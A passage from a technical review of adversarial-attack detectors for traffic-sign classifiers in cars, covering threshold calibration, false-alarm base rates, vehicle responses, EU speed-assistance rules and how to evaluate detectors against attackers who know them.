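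Less careful ways of setting a threshold can miss the target false-alarm rate by more. *ConformalGuard* (2026) compares methods of setting thresholds for language models that screen emails for phishing. With a target of 1% false alarms, conformal thresholds kept the rate at or below the target. The other methods missed it by 1.2 percentage points on average, and one overshot it by 3 points.

No method of setting the threshold helps if the calibration signs differ from those on the road. Training images are a poor choice because the classifier was fitted to them, which may partly explain why ODIN's threshold flagged 92% of clean German signs. Near-copies make the calibration set look larger than it is. The 12,630 test images in GTSRB show only about 421 physical signs, and the lowest false-alarm rate that n independent signs can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), or about 0.24% for 421 signs. Counting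 every image as independent would wrongly put that limit at 0.01%.

Attacked images can also help set the threshold, but mainly if they resemble the attacks the detector will face. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 24 monitors rejected images that were misclassified for any reason, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers. Thresholds worked best when set using normal images and examples of the threat used in the test, such as FGSM. When that threat was missing, using normal images with eight other threats, including other attacks, blur and unfamiliar classes, did no better than using normal images alone on one overall measure and worse on another. The mixture spread the scores so widely that the threshold suited none of the threats well.

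### One threshold or one for each sign

A single threshold for all signs can meet its target overall and still flag some types of sign far more often than others. If rare signs make up 5% of the total, a detector could flag 0.5% of the common signs and 10.5% of the rare ones, for an overall rate of 1%. Separate thresholds avoid this, but the car has to choose one based on the predicted label, so a stop sign misread as a speed limit of 45 gets the threshold for 45 signs.

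Setting a separate threshold for each sign class takes far more data. The GTSRB training set has images of only seven physical 20 km/h signs, compared with 69 "keep right" signs. The table gives the lowest false alarm rate that each number of calibration signs could guarantee.

| Independent calibration signs of one type | Lowest rate they can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 7 (all the 20 km/h signs in the training set) | 12.5% |
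| 69 (all the "keep right" signs in the training set) | 1.4% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

If a builder asks for a 1% false-alarm rate with only seven signs, k is larger than n and no score is high enough to be the threshold, so the detector would never raise an alarm for that label. Rare signs therefore get either frequent false alarms or no protection.

Testing has the same difficulty. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) studies the related problem of giving guarantees for each class when a classifier returns several possible labels. It finds that results for the worst class mean little with fewer than about 35 test examples per class. For an attack detector with an actual false alarm rate of 1%, 35 clean signs would produce no alarms about 70% of the time.

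Grouping similar signs is a reasonable compromise. Speed limits account for about a third of GTSRB, or roughly 430 physical signs in the training set, and that many calibration signs would support a false-alarm rate of about 0.23%. The guarantee would cover only the group as a whole, so the detector could still flag the 20 km/h sign more often than the others. But *Predicted Class Correction* points out that no method can guarantee a rate for a single class without any examples of it.

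### Why most alarms are false

At one of its thresholds, VisionGuard caught 80% of stickered signs and flagged 19% of clean ones. Suppose one sign in 10,000 is attacked, though the real rate may be far lower. Out of a million signs, the detector would then catch 80 of the 100 attacked ones but also flag about 190,000 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 2,400 would be real.

In general, if a is the share of signs that are attacked, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

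a·d / (a·d + (1 − a)·f)

| False alarm rate | False alarms per million signs | Attacks caught | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 189,981 | 80 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 5% | 49,995 | 80 | 1 in 626 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 80 | 1 in 126 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 80 | 1 in 13 or 14 |

Raising the detection rate hardly helps. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, only one alarm in 1,900 would be real at a false alarm rate of 19%. Email screening has a milder form of the problem. *ConformalGuard* gives the example of a company that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1% would send its analysts about 500 legitimate emails a day. Phishing emails in that example are 100 times as common as attacked signs in the table.

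The last row of the table also requires a much better detector than the first. If clean and attacked scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 80% of attacks with a 19% false-alarm rate has an AUC of about 0.89. Moving its threshold until it flags only 0.1% of clean signs would cut its detection rate to about 9%. Catching 80% of attacks at that false-alarm rate would take an AUC of about 0.997.

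The AUC can hide this because it gives equal weight to every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%, and rates below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of that range. A detector that caught nothing below a 0.1% false alarm rate and everything above it would have an AUC of 0.999. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUC of 0.98 catches fewer than half of the attacks at a 0.1% false alarm rate. Papers on attack detectors for cars should therefore report the detection rate at a few very low false alarm rates.

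Measures that balance the two error rates have the same weakness. Dang and colleagues found that the usual practice of accepting 95% of correct predictions did worse than choosing the threshold with the highest g-mean, the square root of the product of the detection rate and the share of normal images that pass. But they used balanced measures and test sets where threats were common. The detector with 80% detection and 19% false alarms has a g-mean of 0.80. One with 40% detection and 0.1% false alarms has a g-mean of only 0.63, but one in 26 of its alarms would be real. When attacks are rare, fixing a very low false alarm rate is a better rule than maximizing the g-mean.

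Some alarms on clean signs would still be useful because the classifier has misread the sign. *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* (Salisbury, 2026) reports road tests of intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which finds the speed limit from cameras and map data and shows it to the driver. The best of three cars got about one speed-limit change in ten wrong, and the worst got one in four wrong. *Speed limit warning fail* (Hyde, 2026) identifies the worst as the MG ZS. At the assumed attack rate, such errors would be at least 1,000 times as common as attacks. Some probably come from maps or from software that applies a correctly read sign to the wrong road, and no check of the image could catch those. A builder should still count how many alarms on clean signs coincide with a wrong reading.

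### How false alarms add up

A false alarm rate means little without its unit. If a detector flags 5% of clean frames and the car reacts to any single alarm, 30 independent frames of one sign give at least one false alarm with a probability of

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

If false alarms were independent across a sign's 30 frames, keeping the false-alarm rate for the whole sign at 1% would require a rate of about 0.03% per frame. Real frames resemble each other, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate per frame would have a rate per sign between 5%, if all 30 frames always agree, and 79%, if they are independent.

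The most direct solution is to calibrate on whole drives. The builder records many clean drives past different signs, applies the same vote or other rule that the car will use, and takes one score from each drive. If the car reacts to any single alarm, that score is the highest from any frame in the drive. The four steps above then give a threshold for drives instead of frames, so the builder doesn't need to estimate how strongly the frames depend on each other. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses conformal prediction in a similar way for robots, with a guarantee that covers a whole trajectory. This method needs a lot of data, since a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per drive requires at least 999 clean drives.

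False alarms also add up from sign to sign. A driver who passes 50 signs a day would get one about every two days if the false-alarm rate were 1% per sign, and about every three weeks if it were 0.1%.

### What the car does after an alarm

If one alarm in N is real, a response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents on a real alarm is more than N − 1 times the harm it causes on a false one. When one alarm in 2,400 is real, probably nothing more intrusive than a small dashboard symbol is justified. A short warning might be justified when the rate is one in 13 or 14.

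| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the reading | The car ignores a genuine sign | The car acts on the attacker's reading |
| Use map data | An outdated map may replace a correct reading | The false reading may override a correct map |
| Warn the driver | Annoyance, and less attention to later warnings | The driver may trust the wrong sign on the dashboard |
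| Slow down | Needless braking, with a risk to traffic behind | The car keeps its speed or follows a false limit |

Most research on attack detectors assumes that an alarm leads to discarding the reading. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe detectors as rejecting a suspicious image before it reaches the classifier, although a detector that uses the classifier's activations or outputs has to let it run first. The harm from discarding a reading depends on the sign. A car that misses a rise in the limit from 50 to 70 keeps an unnecessarily low limit, but one that misses a drop from 100 to 50 keeps a limit twice the legal one. *On-road driving*, from the European car-safety rating programme Euro NCAP, makes the same distinction, calling overestimated limits dangerous and underestimated ones frustrating. Discarding a stop sign is worse still, because the car then behaves as if someone had hidden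 the sign.

A car could also keep the reading and mark it as doubtful. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules for ISA, requires the system to tell the driver when it can't determine the speed limit because a sign is missing, obstructed or ambiguous. If the system shows an assumed limit, it must put a question mark beside it. The listed reasons don't include suspected tampering, but the same symbol would suit it well, since a false alarm would inconvenience the driver only slightly.

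Map data can often supply the correct speed limit, and the regulation describes a combination of camera, satellite positioning and digital maps as the most reliable option. The map is probably best used to confirm a suspicious reading. If both give the same limit, the car can ignore the alarm. If they differ, the car shouldn't automatically use the map's limit, because the map may be missing the sign. The regulation requires tests of whether cars recognise signs that aren't in their map, so that they can read temporary signs at roadworks. A false alarm would do the most harm there, because the car would fall back on the normal, higher limit. A permanent sign can also be newer than the map, since manufacturers only have to offer updates once a year.

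A simpler check, which needs no map, is to reject speed limits that aren't used in the country. The Thatcham tests found cars displaying limits that don't exist on British roads, such as 5, 15 and 100 mph, and Salisbury quotes a Thatcham engineer recommending that cars filter these out. The filter would also reject an attacker's fake sign if it showed such a limit.

Warnings work only if drivers tolerate them. The European Commission limits the sound that accompanies a speeding warning to five seconds, expressly to minimise annoyance, and lets drivers switch the system off until the car is next started. If a detector often raises false alarms, drivers could switch off a sign reader that otherwise works.

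Slowing the car is the response that does the most harm when the alarm is false. EU rules let intelligent speed assistance slow a car by at most 3 metres per second every second, and the driver can override it. At that rate, a car takes 4.6 seconds and almost 100 metres to go from 100 to 50 km/h, which is gentle compared with an emergency stop but would still surprise the driver behind. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) reports that about half of drivers would accept a system that actively slows the car. Such systems may become more common, as an unconfirmed press report, Caradisiac's *L’Europe cherche à freiner automatiquement votre voiture* (2026), describes EU plans to require automatic slowing by 2030. Errors in reading signs would then matter more, whether or not an attack caused them.

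An attacker may also want to cause alarms. This can be easier than fooling the classifier, since a mark on the sign only has to look suspicious. If the car discards suspicious readings, a few odd stickers could make it ignore a stop sign that the classifier still reads correctly. If the car brakes instead, the same stickers could slow every car with that detector at one spot on a busy road. The response should therefore be safe even when someone triggers it on purpose, which is a reason to prefer the question mark and the map check to discarding or braking.

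### Danger removed and driving lost

Error rates leave out these consequences, so Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose scoring a monitor by its effect on the whole system. For each image, the tester assigns a safety score S and a mission score M, which says how well the system can carry on with its task. Averages over the test set then give three measures:

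- Safety gain = average of (S with the monitor − S without it)
- Residual hazard = average of (S with perfect predictions − S with the monitor)
- Availability cost = average of (M without the monitor − M with it)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the danger without the detector. In the simplest version, S is 0 for a misread sign without an alarm and 1 otherwise, while M is 0 for a correctly read sign with an alarm and 1 otherwise. Suppose a classifier misreads 50 of 1,000 signs, and the detector flags 30 of those and 95 of the 950 correctly read signs. The safety gain is then 0.030, the residual hazard 0.020 and the availability cost 0.095.

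So far the scores only restate the error rates, but they can also reflect how serious each mistake is. Guerin and colleagues give the example that reading a speed limit of 30 as 20 is less severe than reading a stop sign as a limit of 30. Suppose that five of the 50 misreadings are severe and lower S by 1, while the other 45 lower it by only 0.1. The detector's 30 correct alarms give a detection rate of 60% whichever misreadings they catch. If they include all five severe cases, the safety gain is 0.0075 and the residual hazard is 0.002. If they include none, the gain is 0.003 and the residual hazard is 0.0065.

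The same monitor can score well on one set of measures and poorly on another. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that had to brake for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, and in 53 runs they disturbed its camera images with smoke, glare, noise and other faults. Their monitor checked for low contrast and for objects that appeared suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car.

| What the scores measure | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
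|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the object detector in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Judged frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors with little downside. Over whole runs, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80 percentage points. Much of the difference arose because alarms were frequent and a single false one ended the run. The simulation exaggerates the lost driving time, since a real car could start moving again, but it shows how an error rate that is acceptable per frame can be too high over a whole drive.

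### What the rules require

The EU has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in all new cars since July 2024. In a test drive, normally 400 km long, the system must show the correct limit over at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three road types. It must also recognise a speed-limit sign no later than two seconds after the car passes it, except at very low speeds.

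Measuring by distance is lenient, since the car that got one speed-limit change in four wrong in the Thatcham tests was still right over 91.3% of the distance. A car that passes the distance test may also still break the speed limit. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a road-safety group found that Tesla's system frequently drove too fast.

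The ISA rules contain no test with deliberately altered signs. They apply to signs without significant damage and count vandalism as damage, so a sign with attack stickers would normally fall outside the test. The testers may also agree to exclude an error caused by a very lifelike sign that doesn't apply to the road, which could excuse some appearing attacks. The security requirement covers simple unauthorised changes to the ISA system itself, not to the signs it reads.

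Broader vehicle standards seem to leave the same gap. In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a Delft master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority, Gao reviewed the UN rules on vehicle cybersecurity and automated lane keeping, the ISO/SAE 21434 cybersecurity standard and the EU regulation on fully automated vehicles. Gao found that none dealt adequately with adversarial attacks on perception, although later amendments may have changed this.

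A manufacturer can still fit an attack detector, but its false alarms could make the car fail approval. Suppose an ISA system shows the right speed limit over 95% of the distance. If the detector discards one in ten correct readings, and each time the car shows a wrong limit until the next sign, the figure drops to 85.5% and the car fails. If the detector discards one in 100, the figure drops only to about 94% and the car passes.

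## Testing against attackers who know the detector

Most published detection rates come from fixed attacks, which are computed against the classifier alone. An informed attacker knows both the classifier and the detector, and looks for an image that gets past both. The detection rate can then be far lower, and tests with fixed attacks don't measure the drop.

### Why a fixed attack says so little

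PGD and similar programs search for any change that makes the classifier wrong, without using the attack detector's score. A detection rate of 95% therefore applies only to the images that one program tends to produce. Many other images within the same perturbation budget may mislead the classifier, and an informed attacker needs just one with a low suspicion score. Suppose each successful attack image has an independent 5% chance of passing the detector. An attacker who can check 50 of them in advance has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of finding at least one that passes.

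*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) uses CLIP to compare each image with 70 general descriptions of animals, vehicles, scenes and so on, then trains a small network to recognise the patterns of similarity that attacks produce. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC fell from 0.989 under fixed PGD to 0.824 when the attack also targeted the detector. If the scores for clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, the lowest rate to which misses and false alarms can both be held rises from about 5% to about 26%. The two tests used slightly different set-ups, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole drop.

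Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish attackers who are unaware of the detector, those who know its type but have to estimate the rest, and those who know everything. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that tests should assume full knowledge, as cryptographers have long done. They call tests with fixed attacks "of very limited utility". A defence may still rely on a small secret, like an encryption key, if the secret is easy to replace and cannot be worked out by using the system. A detector in a car would probably fail the second condition, because anyone can buy the car, show it altered signs and watch the dashboard.

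Many published attack detectors have failed against informed attackers. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 defences. NIST reports that researchers have repeatedly tested defences against fairly weak attackers, only for stronger attacks to break them. This is a good reason to distrust a detector that has faced only fixed attacks, though it doesn't prove that every detector will fail.

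### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the difference in difficulty between noticing that a sign has been altered and reading it correctly anyway is smaller than it seems. In his definition, a system with an attack detector protects an image at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly without an alarm and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or raises an alarm.

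Suppose a system protects 90% of images at a distance of 8/255. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that never raises an alarm and still labels at least 90% of images correctly under any attack within half that distance, 4/255. The new classifier handles an image u in two steps:

1. Run the original system on u. If there is no alarm, keep the label.
2. If there is an alarm, search all the images within 4/255 of u for one that raises no alarm, and use its label.

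Let u be an altered stop sign within 4/255 of a protected clean image x. The search is certain to find an image that raises no alarm, because x is in range and raises none. The image it finds, v, may differ from x, but it is within 4/255 of u and therefore within 8/255 of x. The original system gives every image that close to x either the label "stop" or an alarm. Since v raises no alarm, its label is "stop".

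The proof also works in the other direction. A classifier that withstands changes of up to 4/255 can be turned into a detector for attacks of up to 8/255. The detector raises an alarm if the classifier gives any image within 4/255 of the input a different label from the input's. (The detector that estimates a Lipschitz limit uses a similar search.) The image halfway between a clean image and its attacked version is within 4/255 of both. The classifier labels this midpoint correctly, so the midpoint's label differs from the attacked image's and triggers the alarm. This method reduces clean accuracy somewhat, because the detector also flags any clean image whose label a change of up to 4/255 could alter.

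The two tasks are therefore equally hard except for the factor of two in distance and the extra computation. The new classifier needs far too much computation to run in a car, since no practical method can reliably search all the images near a given input to a deep network. The result still matters because the conversion needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy under attack on the training images but does much worse on new ones. This part of the argument is empirical, and someone may yet find a way to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust.

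An attack detector can still be useful under the theorem, since doubling the distance is a real gain. The best results with guarantees fit this pattern closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a system with a detector reached 37% at 8/255. A detector may also do well against attackers who lack the knowledge or skill to find the worst image within the budget.

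The theorem also doesn't cover stickers. It applies only if the distance between two images is never more than the sum of their distances from a third, and the area of a patch doesn't meet this condition. If two altered signs each differ from an original by one small patch, but in different places, no single patch of that size turns one into the other.

Tramèr's definition also counts every alarm on an altered image as a success, even if the change was harmless and the alarm makes the car ignore a real stop sign. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) instead penalizes rejecting an altered image, and the penalty can depend on how much the image has changed.

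### Checking whether a result is plausible

The theorem gives readers a quick test of published error rates. The share of images that a system claims to protect is at least

1 − (false alarm rate + miss rate + classifier's error rate on clean images)

The reader then compares this share with the accuracy of the best robust classifier at half the perturbation budget. When Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. For example, the Mahalanobis detector implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of 10/255, when the best known classifier reached 59%.

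The main reason was that most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. The comparison is right for anyone relying on a detector for security, though it is harsh on any designers who never meant to claim protection against informed attackers. The 59% dates from 2022, so anyone using the test today needs a newer figure.

A test with informed attackers can also be too weak. One detector for handwritten digits reportedly missed at most 5% of such attacks, with at most 20% false alarms. But the attackers were allowed to change each image by more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. They could have replaced one digit with another, so the test can't have come close to the worst case.

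### A second model that checks the first

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) describes an attack detector trained with informed attackers in mind. The detector leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. The verifier is then trained to give the original label both for clean images and for images altered to mislead the classifier and challenge the verifier.

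After training, the classifier assigns a label, and the verifier computes its own probability p for that label. The suspicion score is 1 − p, and each label has its own threshold. Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a stop sign "speed limit 45", and the verifier gives that label a probability of 0.15. The score is 0.85, which triggers an alarm if the threshold for "speed limit 45" is 0.70. If the attack also raises the verifier's probability to 0.40, the score drops to 0.60 and the image passes, even if "stop" is still the verifier's most probable label.

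Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a threshold for each label using clean images held out of training, so that 95% of the images given that label scored below it. Labels with fewer than 20 such images used a common threshold. On new clean images, the false alarm rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%.

The tests used CIFAR-10, SVHN's house numbers and STL-10, but no traffic signs. Every attack aimed for a particular wrong label and targeted both the classifier and the verifier. The table shows the share of successful attacks that raised no alarm, averaged over three training runs with 1,000 attacked images each. The last column shows results for PGD attacks directly targeting each of four other detectors, which used softmax confidence, energy, a simplified Mahalanobis distance and a trained check of the activations.

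| Images | PGD, L-infinity limit 8/255 | Two other attacks with the same limit | Carlini-Wagner type, L2 limit 3.0 | Four other detectors under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 57.1% and 57.5% | 95.6% | 98% to 100% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 56.0% and 56.8% | 94.5% | 97% to 99% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 51.2% and 51.3% | 37.6% | 99.7% to 100% |

The last column is perhaps the most important for anyone choosing a detector. In Gasimov's tests on German signs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of at least 0.90 under fixed PGD. In *Learning to Verify*, a simplified version had an AUC of 0.006 on CIFAR-10 when PGD targeted it directly, so attacked images almost always looked more normal to it than clean ones. The tests used different images and methods, but the gap is so large that the attacker's knowledge of the detector probably explains most of it.

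The verifier did much better than the other detectors but still missed more than half of the L-infinity attacks. With a threshold that flagged 1% of clean CIFAR-10 images, it would have missed about 78% of the PGD attacks. By Tramèr's formula, its results imply the system protects about 30% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. This claim is plausible, because the best robust classifier in his comparison correctly classified 79% at 4/255.

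Nearly all of the benefit came from training on attacks that challenged the verifier. Without this training, 99.8% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 passed. The method also uses "activation signatures", patterns typical of each class, to make the training attacks harder to recognise. These signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but raised the share of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that passed from 51% to 57%.

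### Why the two limits gave such different results

The verifier was trained only on PGD images with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Those images did not include large changes to a few pixels, which an L2 limit allows.

The L2 limit was also looser. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the full L-infinity limit, gives an L2 distance of only 1.74. An L2 limit of 3.0 therefore allows every change that the L-infinity limit allows, along with many larger ones. Whatever the verifier has learned, the best possible L2 attack must do at least as well as the best L-infinity attack.

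The STL-10 results, where fewer L2 attacks passed, support this explanation. The original STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels, and the system took about four times as long to process each one as a CIFAR-10 image, which suggests that Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept them larger than the CIFAR-10 images. At full size, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 5.2, so an L2 limit of 3.0 is comparatively strict. The size of the limit probably explains a good part of the difference between 57% and 96%, but separating its effect from that of the unfamiliar kind of change would require tests with several L2 limits.

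Under the L2 attack on CIFAR-10, the detector flagged a smaller share of attacked images (4.4%) than of clean ones (5.6%), even though its AUC of 0.65 was above chance.

### A checklist for reading a claim

Carlini and colleagues offer a much longer checklist and warn against following it blindly, because a defence could pass every item and still be useless. For attack detectors on signs, five questions matter most.

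1. Was the attack detector itself a target? The attack should have had access to the whole system. It should also have been strong enough that doubling the number of steps no longer helped, and it should have succeeded at least as often as a fixed attack. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, the measured accuracy under attack comes from patches computed against the undefended network, so informed attackers might do more damage. The guarantee that the defence gives for some images holds against any attacker, but only for a patch covering up to 2.4% of the image.

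2. Did the test include attacks unseen in training? They should differ in kind as well as in name. Two of the unseen attacks in *Learning to Verify* had the same norm and limit as the training attack, and one of them ended with a PGD search, so it is no surprise that the results were nearly identical. The L2 attack was a much better test.

3. Did the paper state the perturbation budget? A reader needs the number, the norm, the range of pixel values and the image size. Results at several budgets are better still, up to one at which the attack always succeeds.

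4. Did it report false alarms on clean, dirty and snowy signs? Each group needs its own rate, at the same threshold as the miss rate. An AUC is no substitute. For GraphRectify, Vashagh and Razavi-Far report an average AUC of 0.877 under informed attacks, but the detector was right only 70.8% of the time at its actual threshold. If half the images were attacked, the two error rates add up to about 58%, and the accuracy doesn't show how much of that is false alarms.

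5. Did the researchers use physical signs? *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a real 35 mph sign with two printed bars covering about 19% of its surface. Four networks classified photographs taken from up to 4.6 metres away, and the paper's training method raised the number of correct readings from 6 to 12 out of 16. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one sign at four distances, and the attacker had no access to the network under test.

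### Is an imperfect attack detector worth having?

The argument for using an imperfect detector is that it makes attacks harder. A printed pattern already has to work at different distances and in different light, and with a detector it also has to evade detection. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes this argument for a detector that watches for the many similar images an attacker sends while searching for one that works. An attacker who knew the detector still succeeded, but only with substantial noise. The argument is weaker for traffic signs because stickers are visible anyway and attackers can pass them off as graffiti.

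Real attackers may also be less sophisticated than the ones in research papers. NIST cites a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. About 100 were deliberate evasions that used simple methods such as cropping and blurring. The sample may be misleading, because the detector could have passed more skilful evasions without marking them as uncertain. Carlini and colleagues say that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars, in which case a modest obstacle might deter many of them.

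The argument against using the detector is that it can create false confidence. Suppose one sign in 10,000 is attacked and the car's detector has the verifier's error rates on CIFAR-10. If the attacker used the L-infinity attacks, about one in 16,500 of the signs that raised no alarm would be attacked, which is only a small improvement. With the L2 attack, it would be about one in 9,900, slightly worse than for a sign picked at random. A manufacturer that relaxed its other checks whenever the detector raised no alarm would make the car less safe.

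The extra work for the attacker may also be temporary. Cars of the same model usually run the same software, so once one person finds a pattern that works, others can copy it. Meanwhile, drivers keep getting false alarms, even if nobody attacks a sign on their route.

An imperfect attack detector is much easier to justify as a trigger for a quick extra check than as a reason to trust the traffic-sign classifier more.
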